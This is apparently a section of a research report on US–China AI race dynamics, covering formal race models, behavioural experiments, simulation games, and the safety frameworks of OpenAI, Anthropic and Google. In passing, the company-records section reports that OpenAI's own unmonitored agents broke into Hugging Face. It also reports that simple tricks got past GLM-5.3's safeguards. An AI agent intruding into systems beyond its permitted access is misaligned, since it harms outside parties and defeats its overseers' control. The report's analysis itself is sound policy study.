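The number m is the decisiveness of the race. If m is 0, the winner is random. If m is 6, an advantage of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. As m grows, the race approaches the one in Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the slightest advantage guarantees a win.

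Revealing capabilities then leads states to compete less if they discover they are far apart, but to cut safety to get ahead if they discover they are close. In one example with an enmity of 0.9, publishing capabilities reduces the risk if m is below 6 and increases it if m is above 6. When luck matters a lot, a small gain from skipping precautions isn't worth the danger, even against an equal rival.

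Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be less decisive early on, when nobody knows which approach will work, and more decisive when the technology refines an existing one. On that reasoning, the case for publishing accurate comparisons of American and Chinese AI is strongest while the route to AGI is uncertain. Beliefs about decisiveness can also be wrong, and Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid and certain progress may lead states to take unnecessary risks.

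Two of their extensions apply fairly directly to AI. In one, the loser's technology can also cause a disaster, so each side's own caution protects it less and each side is less careful. In the other, states differ in how much they mind a disaster, and a careful state cuts safety when it faces a careless one. Developers in California might therefore lower their standards if they believed Beijing would ignore safety, even if the lag stayed the same.

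*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a longer race, in which two states gradually learn about a technology. In each period, they decide whether to use it now or wait until they understand it better. The newest version gives a better chance of winning but is more likely to cause a disaster. Each state can always see how much the other knows, so the results reflect the size of the gap between them rather than secrecy.

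In this model, a close race can be safer than an uneven one. *Safety Not Guaranteed* predicts that when hostility is moderate or the trailing state has little chance of winning, that state will not use a risky version of the technology unless it catches up. But if the trailing state is very hostile and its technology is good enough to win, it may gamble on deploying early, and the leader may then take more risks too. Stafford and colleagues compare this to a footrace, in which the runners most tempted to take a shortcut are those who are behind but still have a chance. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, found a similar tendency in human players.

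In Armstrong and colleagues' race with known capabilities, by contrast, a smaller gap always makes the leader less safe, because the weaker team can't get lucky. Stafford and colleagues' reasoning implies that if Chinese labs are capable but frustrated, either helping them catch up or putting the lead beyond their reach might make them more careful. Stafford and colleagues caution against using the model as a recipe, and suggest that reducing hostility may work better than managing the gap. They also expect that ending secrecy would calm some hostile rivals by bringing them level, but would turn some hopeless laggards into capable ones. A state with a temporary advantage might hurry to use it before it disappeared.

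Labs also have models that nobody outside has seen. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) covers firms that have agreed to go slowly but can hide their progress until they deploy a product. A longer delay before deployment lets a cheating firm build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes the agreement harder to keep.

### The prize and the shared harm

A lab might go too fast because it wants to beat its rivals, or because other people would bear most of the harm if something went wrong. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates the two. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Its main assumptions are:

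- Three labs compete, all in the same country.
- At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe.
- A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have at stake.
- Labs put 50% of their computing power into making models more capable and 5% into safety research. The rest serves customers.
- Half of what the labs have at stake is a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning it.
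- Safety knowledge accumulates over time, so slower development can be safer.

The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan uses them to illustrate a scenario and does not present them as estimates.

Gan then asks how much one more month of delay would have to reduce the danger for a lab to accept it. If one rule set the pace for all three labs, a reduction of 0.25% would make up for the delayed profits, but a racing lab would need 8.3%. About 7.5 percentage points of that come from the contest for the prize, because a lab that waits alone is more likely to lose it. Another 0.5 points come from the shared harm, because each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds.

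| Situation | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule sets the pace for all | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| One rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

More safety research reduces the risk only partly, because labs respond to the lower danger by racing harder. If every lab raises its safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power, spending on capability also rises from 50% to 75%, and the risk falls from 75.0% to 53.6%. With the same 25% spent on safety and a common rule on speed, the risk is 4.1%. Stafford and colleagues found a more extreme response in one example, where cutting the risk of using the newest technology from just over 20% to just under 17% makes both sides start using it at every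 stage, which raises the total risk.

How much of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule is due to the prize depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the prize first closes 91% of the gap. If the labs first start to count the full harm of their own speed, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the prize after that closes only 39% of the original gap. The average of the two orders is 65%, or 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

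Gan's model includes no Chinese labs. Competition for customers among three American companies is enough to produce the whole race, which fits with what lab employees wrote about pressure at work. But leaving China out also makes the common rule look easier than it would be. When Gan lets one of the three labs slow down alone, the other two reduce their capability spending only from 50% to 35%, and the risk is still 57%. An American rule that didn't bind Chinese labs might have a similar problem, and its severity would depend on how close those labs were to the American ones.

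### A lead as room for safety

Armstrong and colleagues' formula supports Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument for a healthy lead. With an enmity of 0.8, increasing the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 reduces the risk from 75% to 50%, and a lead of 0.8 removes it. With a bigger lead, the leader can give up some of it to take precautions and still win. This supports chip controls in particular, because they hold the rival back without requiring the leader to skip precautions. A lab that gets ahead by dropping tests doesn't increase its lead in the formula, D, which is the difference in capability before either side gives up any for safety.

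However, D is the lead over the second-best team, whatever country that team is in. Suppose an American lab is 0.4 ahead of its Chinese rival, whose enmity is 0.8, and 0.05 ahead of another American lab, whose enmity is only 0.2. Against the Chinese rival alone, it could choose a safety level of 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5, but the American rival limits it to 0.05 ÷ 0.2 = 0.25. Doubling the lead over China would make no difference to its safety. Aschenbrenner's argument works much better for a single national project, or for companies that have agreed on common rules, than for several companies a few weeks apart.

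Efforts to increase the lead may also make the rival more hostile. If export controls on chips widened the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety would fall slightly, from 0.4 to 0.375. Neither Armstrong and colleagues' model nor the later ones calculate how export controls affect enmity.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when a country would use its lead to stop. Two of them work for the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. In their model, two states each choose either to race, with a 15% risk of disaster if they win, or to pause and be completely safe. The key number is the ratio of the harm from losing control of the AI to the benefit of winning safely. A ratio of 1 means the harm would be as large as the benefit.

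In one case of Roussel and colleagues' model, two states are equal, each gains nothing if the other wins, and luck has only a small effect on the outcome. According to their formulas, both states race if the cost is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each is willing to pause if the other does, so the result depends on whether they trust each other. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

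If one state has a lead of 0.2, it will pause even against a racing rival once the cost exceeds about 1.4. Its rival joins the pause only when the cost is above about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses while its rival races and has a 38% chance of overtaking it. Here a lead does produce restraint, and the leader needs less trust than it would against an equal. But it also has to accept a substantial chance of losing to a country that took more risks, which is what supporters of speed worry about.

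### The assumptions that decide the dispute

*Against racing to AGI*, by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, presents the case for racing, which it rejects, as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does best by acting selfishly although both would gain from cooperation. A country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. With these payoffs, a country does better by racing whatever the other does.

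The numbers depend on four assumptions: AGI is achievable soon, whoever controls it first can dominate everyone else, it matters enormously who that is, and the rival is racing or soon will be. If it matters enormously who controls AGI first but the winner can't dominate everyone else, being second is unpleasant but not a disaster, and the 0 should be higher. The 4 is doubtful too, because it is right only if racing alone is safe for the winner. If the danger of losing control makes racing alone worth less than 3, each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does. The problem is then trust and verification, which governments have more ways to deal with than a true prisoner's dilemma.

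People who favor speed also have an argument that doesn't depend on China. Researchers may need advanced models, both as subjects of study and as assistants, to learn how to control such models. If so, slowing AI development also slows safety research, and a lab that uses its lead to wait mostly wastes it.

Gan's model makes the opposite assumption. In it, a year of safety research at the normal level of effort cuts the danger at every later stage by nearly two-thirds, however advanced the models are. Gan chose that figure, rather than measuring it, so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. The AI Futures Project judged that a government cap on each company's risk would bring the risk to 40%, and Gan assumed that a pause would do the same. If the labs learned nothing from safety research, delay would only prolong their exposure to danger, and they would go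 at full speed even under the common rule.

The value of a lead therefore depends heavily on what a lab can do with an extra month. If it can find and fix problems in its existing model, a few months' lead over China is worth using for that work. Otherwise, a more accurate estimate of how far China lags won't make the lab's AI much safer.

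## Experiments and simulation games: what people do when they fall behind

Real people may be more careful or more reckless than the developers in the mathematical models, and may react to things most of the models leave out, such as what a rival did last time. Researchers have studied this using a paid race between strangers, surveys that show people different messages about a rival, and long role-playing games about governments and AI companies.

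### A race for two pounds

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited players through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each player ran an imaginary company racing another player's for "technological supremacy". The instructions mentioned neither AI nor China. In every round, both players simultaneously chose between Safe development, which moved a company one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. A race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

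Players earned game money in every round:

| Player's choice | Opponent plays Safe | Opponent plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The player with more steps at the end won another 100, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. The danger of playing Unsafe was a setback, which wiped out everything the winner had earned in the race:

chance of a setback = maximum risk × share of rounds played Unsafe

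The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. Losers never had setbacks.

One of the sample screens shows a sixth round in which the first player chooses Unsafe and earns 2.4, while the second chooses Safe and earns 0.6. The computer then draws a 5, which ends the race, as any number up to 20 would. If both players chose Safe in the first five rounds, the first player wins by 6.5 steps to 6 and holds 107.4. With a maximum risk of 60%, one Unsafe choice in six means a 10% chance of losing it all, so the player gets about 97 on average. With a maximum risk of 90%, the average is still about 91. A sixth Safe choice would have led to a tie and a guaranteed 56.

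A player who is sure to lose has even less reason to be careful. Unsafe earns more in every round whatever the opponent does, and a player who loses can't have a setback. The rules therefore give people who are far behind a reason to play Unsafe, whether or not they are afraid of losing.

### What the players did

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their two main predictions before collecting the data, and neither held. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected each player's general taste for risk to predict how often that player chose Unsafe. They measured this taste by having players pick one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 to a coin toss between 2 and 70.

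The main analysis covers 338 players and the 2,888 choices they made from the second round on:

| Maximum risk | Players | Average share of Unsafe choices | Players from South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 69% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 23% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 43% |

Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% version after people didn't behave as their original model predicted. Players chose Unsafe more often in it, and the difference is statistically significant in a simple test, but that test treats the two players in a pair as independent, although they reacted to each other. In an analysis that accounts for pairing and nationality, the difference could be due to chance. The three versions also ran months apart with quite different groups of people, so the result is weak evidence that lower risk made players bolder.

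After both predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. The clearest was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. In one of the two fullest analyses, the coefficient for this is 0.607 in log odds, where odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For players who had just chosen Safe themselves and were about level in the race, an opponent's Unsafe choice therefore multiplies the odds of choosing Unsafe by e^0.607, or about 1.83. This would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%.

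The result in the paper's title, about falling behind, is less secure. In the same analysis, each step a player was behind multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.34, which would turn a 50% chance into 57%. That applies only when both players had just chosen Safe. It also depends on how the data are analyzed:

| Analysis | Opponent just chose Unsafe | One step behind |
|---|---|---|
| Full, ignoring the first-round choice | odds × 1.90 (p = 0.001) | odds × 1.27 (p = 0.113) |
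| Full, allowing for the first-round choice | odds × 1.83 (p = 0.002) | odds × 1.34 (p = 0.048) |
| Registered in advance | odds × 1.33 (p = 0.057) | odds × 1.33 (p = 0.064) |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a pattern at least this strong if there were no real effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The effect of being behind meets that threshold in only one of three tests, and only barely. In the preregistered analysis, which was designed to test the prediction about taste for risk, even the effect of the opponent's choice narrowly misses the threshold. That analysis gives each pair of players its own baseline. Some pairs probably played Unsafe often throughout, and without separate baselines, a habit that two players happen to share can look like a reaction.

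In simpler versions of the analysis, the effect of position reverses, and players who are ahead choose Unsafe slightly more often. This is probably because a player can get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than the opponent, so the leaders include many people who liked Unsafe from the start. Fernández Domingos and Han did not assign positions at random. If they had given a randomly chosen player in each pair a two-step head start, any later difference between leaders and followers would be much easier to interpret.

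The experiment also had no condition in which people played alone. Players chose Unsafe 58% of the time, but they might have chosen it about as often without a rival, because it paid better in every round. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge both problems and warn against reading their results as the causal effect of one round on the next. Han's funding came partly from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, but the paper reports its failed predictions before its more striking exploratory results.

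To explain the pattern, Fernández Domingos and Han simulated a population in which successful strategies spread. When success strongly affects which strategies spread, the best strategy at 10% risk is to play Unsafe every time. At 60% it is to start with Unsafe and then copy the opponent's last move, and at 90% it is to start with Safe and then copy. But the simulation fitted the real players best when success hardly affected which strategies spread, so it offers a possible explanation of their behavior but doesn't test it.

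### Messages about a rival

Survey experiments have one advantage over the race, which is that the researchers decide at random who hears what about a rival. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans in 2018 and published the results the next year. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of their report, describes what happened when they varied what people read about an arms race with China. Everyone first read that, according to leading analysts, "an AI arms race is beginning" between the two countries. A quarter of the respondents read nothing more. The others read one of three short news articles:

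- The United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, with a quote from a senior National Security Council official.
- The race could make a catastrophic war more likely, with a quote from Elon Musk.
- The race could make a catastrophic war more likely, with a quote from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

They then said how far they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the race worse. The other was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages.

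Only the article quoting Musk made a difference, by reducing support for military investment. Zhang and Dafoe put the fall at 27%, but GovAI's *Executive summary* describes it as slight, so the figure does not show that a quarter of the supporters changed their minds. None of the articles changed support for cooperation.

The call to stay ahead of China had no measurable effect, but even the people who read no article had just learned that a race was beginning. The experiment can therefore show only what an extra message adds to the race narrative, not whether hearing the narrative for the first time makes people want to race. The Hawking article contained the same warning about war as the Musk article and changed nothing. Three articles and two statements gave six chances to find an effect, so the one found for the Musk article may have more to do with Musk, or with luck, than with the warning.

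People who wanted more military AI were about as likely as anyone else to want cooperation. GovAI's *Appendix C*, the survey's statistical appendix, reports a correlation of -0.05 between the two answers, where 0 means no relation and -1 means complete opposition. Among people who had read the Musk article, the correlation was -0.12, so a few more of them may have seen the two policies as alternatives.

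Zhang and Dafoe asked some respondents to rate American AI research and others to rate China's. About 46% rated American research above average or the best in the world, and 52% rated Chinese research that highly. Roughly a quarter in each group didn't know. At the time, one study put China's AI capability at about half of America's, and GovAI warned that exaggerating China's capability could worsen tensions. Zhang and Dafoe suggested testing how accurate information about the two countries would change opinions. Such a test would show fairly directly whether correcting a mistaken belief about China changes what people want done.

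### When the other side already has the weapon

Research on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, comes closer to testing the effect of a rival that is ahead. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, found that Americans opposed such weapons in general but became more favorable when a survey described them as protecting American troops or as more effective than the alternatives. Charli Carpenter, whose own 2013 survey had found majority opposition, objected in *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that the experiment asked people to assume things in the weapons' favor. Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that he was testing whether context changes opinions. He pointed out that some respondents had read that the weapons were no more effective than others,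 but conceded that none had read that they were worse.

Carpenter's objection applies to many experiments about rivals. Telling people one alarming fact and then asking their opinion shows that the opinion can change, but not where it would settle after a debate in which someone pointed out that the rival's weapon doesn't work very well.

In a later lecture at Colgate University, Horowitz said that people's moral qualms "go away" when they learn that America's adversaries already have the technology, according to The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*. The student newspaper gives no figures, and "go away" is probably too strong for a shift in survey answers.

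*AI on the Battlefield?*, a 2025 preprint, reports a newer experiment with 2,500 Americans. Those who learned that rivals or allies were already developing lethal autonomous weapons were more supportive of such weapons. The preprint concludes that worries about security can override opposition to them. But an ally's weapons pose little threat, so some of the effect may come from the weapons seeming more normal once other countries are developing them. If so, news that a respected lab in London had dropped a safety test might weaken safety practices elsewhere as much as the same news about a lab in Beijing.

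Competition from other countries did not change support for international limits on military AI. The articles in Zhang and Dafoe's survey did not change support for cooperation either. A politician who hears that voters want to match China therefore can't assume that they no longer support agreements with it.

The kind of enemy a country faces may have little effect on public support for autonomous weapons. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, in which researchers varied whether the opponent was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. The type of opponent did not significantly change support for the weapons, but information about the risk of hitting the wrong target did. Both opponents were hostile, though, and neither was ahead in a technology race.

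All of these experiments are about weapons or military spending, where an opponent's strength is relevant. A safety test on a chatbot is different, because skipping the test doesn't protect anyone from a Chinese chatbot. None of the survey experiments measured whether people would see this difference and keep the test, or feel the same urge to match the rival.

### Playing the race out over several hours

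Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which teams usually represent the American and Chinese governments and two large technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and decides which AI research to pursue, openly or in secret. The teams work toward what the designers call radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what three organizers saw in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

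When research was public, the companies almost always raced each other. They told governments how important safety was, then neglected it until the last turns or tried to get someone else to pay for it. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, at least one usually broke the agreement.

Besides cutting safety, teams that fell behind in the game also acted against their rivals. Stealing a rival's models or methods was among the most common moves. In quite a few games, the second-place bloc launched cyberattacks or military attacks on the leader to stop it from finishing. Players who fell behind in the race experiment could only choose Safe or Unsafe, so they could not steal or attack.

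The organizers report that no team ever delayed deploying the final technology because of safety concerns, although the organizer explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Many players knew about the dangers, and in almost every game at least one team argued for safety. Some games included a pause at an earlier stage of development, and those tended to end better. Restraint may be easier when the final technology is still far off. Players may also have chosen to deploy because they wanted to see how the story ended and because nobody gets hurt in a game.

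These observations are weaker evidence than a controlled trial for several reasons:

- There were no comparison games without a rival, or with a larger lead, so nobody can tell how much of the behavior came from the race.
- The three organizers had helped design the game, decided during play whether the teams' actions worked, and later wrote the paper about it.
- Most of the patterns have no counts, only words such as "often" and "usually." The organizers filled in a report form for 17 of the 43 games and relied partly on memory for the others.
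- The designers built in some of what they observed. They intended companies to race ahead unless governments acted early, and they made AI advance faster than they really expected.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues are open about most of this. Their evidence is better than the race experiment's in one respect, because more than half the players in at least ten games worked in AI development or AI governance. AI companies arranged four of the games for their own people.

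The games also show how Westerners picture China. Players came mostly from Europe and North America. Those on the Chinese government and Chinese company teams often sat together and planned as one without being told to, treating China as a single actor even though its labs and its government have different aims. Players also tended to portray the Chinese government as at least as careful about safety as the American one. Because most of them were Westerners, this is not evidence about Beijing, but it does show that people can imagine a race with China without assuming that China is reckless.

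### From players to labs

Reacting to the opponent's last move is the behavior most likely to carry over to real companies. In other experiments, people who play the same game repeatedly also often cooperate after cooperation and retaliate after betrayal. If labs do the same, an American lab that sees a Chinese lab release a model with few safety tests may become less careful. But copying can also help, because a player who copies will return to Safe when the opponent does.

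However, players saw each other's choices after every round, while a lab usually has to guess how long its rival spent on testing. If it wrongly assumes the rival skipped the tests, it may skip its own. The race experiment can't show how often that would happen, because the screen always gave the correct score and no player could misjudge the gap. The results therefore provide some evidence about acceleration but almost none about distortion.

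The players were members of the public with an average age of 28, and 44% came from South Africa. They had two minutes for each choice and a few pounds at stake. AI engineers have colleagues, a safety framework, and a reputation to lose, all of which encourage caution. They may also own shares worth millions and have a manager with a release date to meet, which could easily make them less cautious. Engineers might therefore be either more or less careful than the players.

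A bigger difference is that a setback in the race destroyed only the winner's own earnings, while an AI disaster could hurt millions of people who had no part in the decision. Some players would probably have chosen Safe more often if a setback had cost a stranger money. But companies may take more risks when others bear most of the harm, as they do in Gan's model. The rule that losers never had setbacks is also unrealistic, because a dangerous model from a lab in second place can cause a disaster too.

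The race shows at most how people respond to any competitor. To find out whether a Chinese competitor affects their choices more than another would, researchers could give AI engineers a realistic release decision and tell a random half that the competitor is Chinese and the other half that it is American. They could also tell half of each group that the competitor is three months behind and the other half that it is nine months behind. They could then compare how many weeks of testing the engineers keep.

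Such an experiment is feasible but not easy. Suppose half the engineers would shorten the tests because of an American competitor and 60% because of a Chinese one. Researchers would need about 390 people in each group, or 780 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The same people could also be used to compare three months with nine. Recruiting them would take about 4,600 invitations at the response rate of the 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, or about 70,000 at the rate of RAND's survey of software engineers. A frontier lab could recruit 780 of its own staff far more easily, though the staff might worry about who would read their answers.

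## Company records: release dates, safety rules and open models

Launch dates, published safety rules and staff comments to reporters partly show how AI labs respond to rivals. Most of the documents mention "competitors" without naming a country, so it takes work to tell whether the pressure came from China, another American lab or customers.

### Launches after DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

After R1 came out, Sam Altman promised to "pull up some releases," but OpenAI's next launch kept to a schedule he had already announced. On January 17, 2025, three days before R1, he wrote that o3-mini, a small reasoning model, was finished and would ship in about two weeks. OpenAI released it on January 31, eleven days after R1, which made it look like a quick reply. The full-size o3 was, if anything, delayed. On February 12 Altman said OpenAI would no longer release it as a separate model, and he changed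 his mind only in April.

R1 seems to have had more effect on price and openness than on release dates. Three days after it appeared, Altman announced that free ChatGPT users would get o3-mini too. In February 2025 OpenAI began to show users more of o3-mini's reasoning, as R1 already did with its own. At the end of March it announced plans for its first open-weight language model since 2019. A company might do all this in response to any cheaper product, whatever country it came from. In July Altman postponed the open-weight model, OpenAI's answer to the Chinese open models, to allow more safety tests, and OpenAI released it in August.

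Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. Three weeks later, OpenAI slowed work on Astra, its strongest upcoming model, because it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's safety framework required the slowdown. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI added that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on models it meant to release, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. It cited the evidence about Astra and a break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents.

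OpenAI's two-week pause was about a seventh of the 95-day lead that Raschka measured when Moonshot released K3's weights. OpenAI also accepted new monitoring that continues to add roughly 20% to the computing power needed, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. On a fixed number of chips, that would stretch a ten-week training run to about twelve weeks. OpenAI might have paused for longer if K3 had never appeared, but the strong new Chinese model did not stop it from following its own rules.

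### Testing time at OpenAI

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test new models, compared with months in the past. Some testers of o3 got less than a week, whereas one person who tested GPT-4 had six months. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* also mentions reports of much shorter safety reviews. The *Financial Times* attributed the hurry to competition and named Meta, Google and Elon Musk's xAI as the competitors.

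This testimony comes from a handful of people, so it can't show how testing time changed from model to model. A shorter review also isn't always worse. OpenAI's safety rules, the *Preparedness Framework*, require automated tests for every model they cover. Slower investigations, such as laboratory studies or attacks on the model by human experts, follow only when the company's safety advisers want more evidence. Automated tests save time, but they measure only the dangers their designers anticipated.

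The record since then is mixed. OpenAI expanded its tests of Astra, and on September 1, 2026, it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model was its first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Two weeks earlier, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covered a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this, saying the team remained. In November it started a pilot in which four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, examine its models and safeguards from inside the company (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). None of this shows how many weeks of testing a typical model now gets.

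The most serious known lapse had a different stated cause. According to Constantin, OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. A lab with no rivals could make that mistake, though a less hurried lab might have been more likely to catch it.

### OpenAI's rule for careless competitors

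The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework covers what OpenAI may do if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to "rigorously confirm" that this had happened. It could then lower the safeguards it requires of its own models in the same field, such as cybersecurity, on three conditions:

- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
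- It announces the change publicly.
- It keeps its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer," and shares information to back this up.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this provision and quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. The criticism centered on OpenAI's statement that "we may adjust our requirements." OpenAI's announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, lists the conditions for doing so in the next sentence.

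The clause names no country, and a rival's speed does not trigger it. If a Chinese lab matched OpenAI with a well-protected model, OpenAI would have no right under the clause to relax its safety rules. A Chinese lab is still more likely than an American one to trigger the clause, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and people can remove the safeguards from a model they run themselves. GLM-5.3 might trigger it, since simple tricks got past its safeguards in most simulated attacks.

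The third condition would then require very little, because almost any safeguard is better than one that usually fails. That leaves the first condition. If criminals can already get help from GLM-5.3, similar help from an OpenAI model adds less harm. But OpenAI's models can do things that GLM-5.3 can't, and loosening the safeguards on those abilities would add a new danger. The further behind the Chinese model is, the weaker OpenAI's case for using the clause. An official or engineer who wrongly thinks China has caught up would overestimate that case.

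Under another passage, OpenAI's safety advisers also consider "the baseline risk from other deployments" when they decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough. The passage doesn't repeat the three conditions, so a rival's careless release could make an OpenAI model look acceptable by comparison without OpenAI announcing any change to its rules.

OpenAI also has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the basic requirements of Californian and European law. Under it, the company does not deploy a model if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level. The harms it covers include more than 50 deaths in a single incident. Lowering a safeguard under the voluntary framework would therefore not be enough to clear a release. OpenAI is also rewriting the voluntary framework, so the competitor clause could change.

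### Anthropic's 2026 revision

Anthropic used to promise more than OpenAI did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless protections kept the risk "below acceptable levels." GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of ability. Anthropic removed that obligation in February 2026.

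The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic won't commit to following the recommendations on its own. It argues that if one lab paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and careful labs would lose the ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen," which means it changed the rule to prepare for a careless rival it expected to meet later.

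Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead." Anthropic (2026) gives a longer explanation in its announcement. Tests had not clearly shown whether models had crossed the danger thresholds, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Governments had moved slowly on safety, and policy had shifted toward "AI competitiveness and economic growth." Some of the planned protections might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. RAND had judged that its highest security level, meant to stop the world's most capable hackers, was "currently not possible."

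The announcement does not mention China. But worry about China is one reason politicians in Washington talk so much about competitiveness, so the comparison may have influenced Anthropic indirectly, through their decision not to regulate the company. Anthropic's documents are not enough to show how much this mattered.

Some of Anthropic's promises depend on its competitors. The first two rows below apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that have probably helped to double the pace of AI progress.

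| Situation | What Anthropic has committed to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| All close competitors have strong protections | Match or exceed them, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
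| A close competitor has weak protections | No commitment to delay |

Anthropic's own table omits the case in the last row, which is the one that people who warn about reckless Chinese labs expect. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider pausing" even in cases it does not list, and in April 2026 it added wording to clarify that it remains free to do so. Its executives at the time would decide whether to pause.

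Under the promise in the first row, Anthropic's duties depend on how far behind it believes its competitors are. Anthropic does not define a "significant lead" or say how soon a competitor must be likely to follow for the promise not to apply. If it thought the nearest competitor was three months behind, it could reasonably decide that the promise did not apply, but at nine months that would be much harder to justify. Published estimates of China's lag include both figures. A mistake about China would affect the decision only if no American lab was closer. If OpenAI or Google was a month behind, Anthropic's lead would be a month whether the Chinese labs were three months behind or nine.

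Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models. If the risk from the whole industry is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly because others would create the danger anyway, it must compare its models and protections with those of competitors in the report and explain how the comparison affected the decision. If the argument plays a major role, the board and a separate trust that oversees the company must approve the report. The old promise was stricter, but these reports could give outsiders a written record of which rivals Anthropic had in mind, which the old policy did not.

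### Google's framework and its weapons pledge

In an earlier version of its safety framework, Google wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. This gave it more freedom than OpenAI's clause, because Google could decline to adopt the protocols even if no rival had released anything dangerous. The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), is dated April 17. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes Google's new set of tracked capability levels and a stricter security standard, but finds that the framework still relies on Google's internal judgment, with little outside accountability. A company that judges its own compliance has less need for a clause about competitors.

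Google referred to international rivalry much more openly when it dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. It had made the pledge in 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon project, and removed it on February 4, 2025. In a blog post that day, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis wrote of a "global competition taking place for AI leadership" and argued that democracies should lead it. They didn't name China, but most readers would have assumed they meant it.

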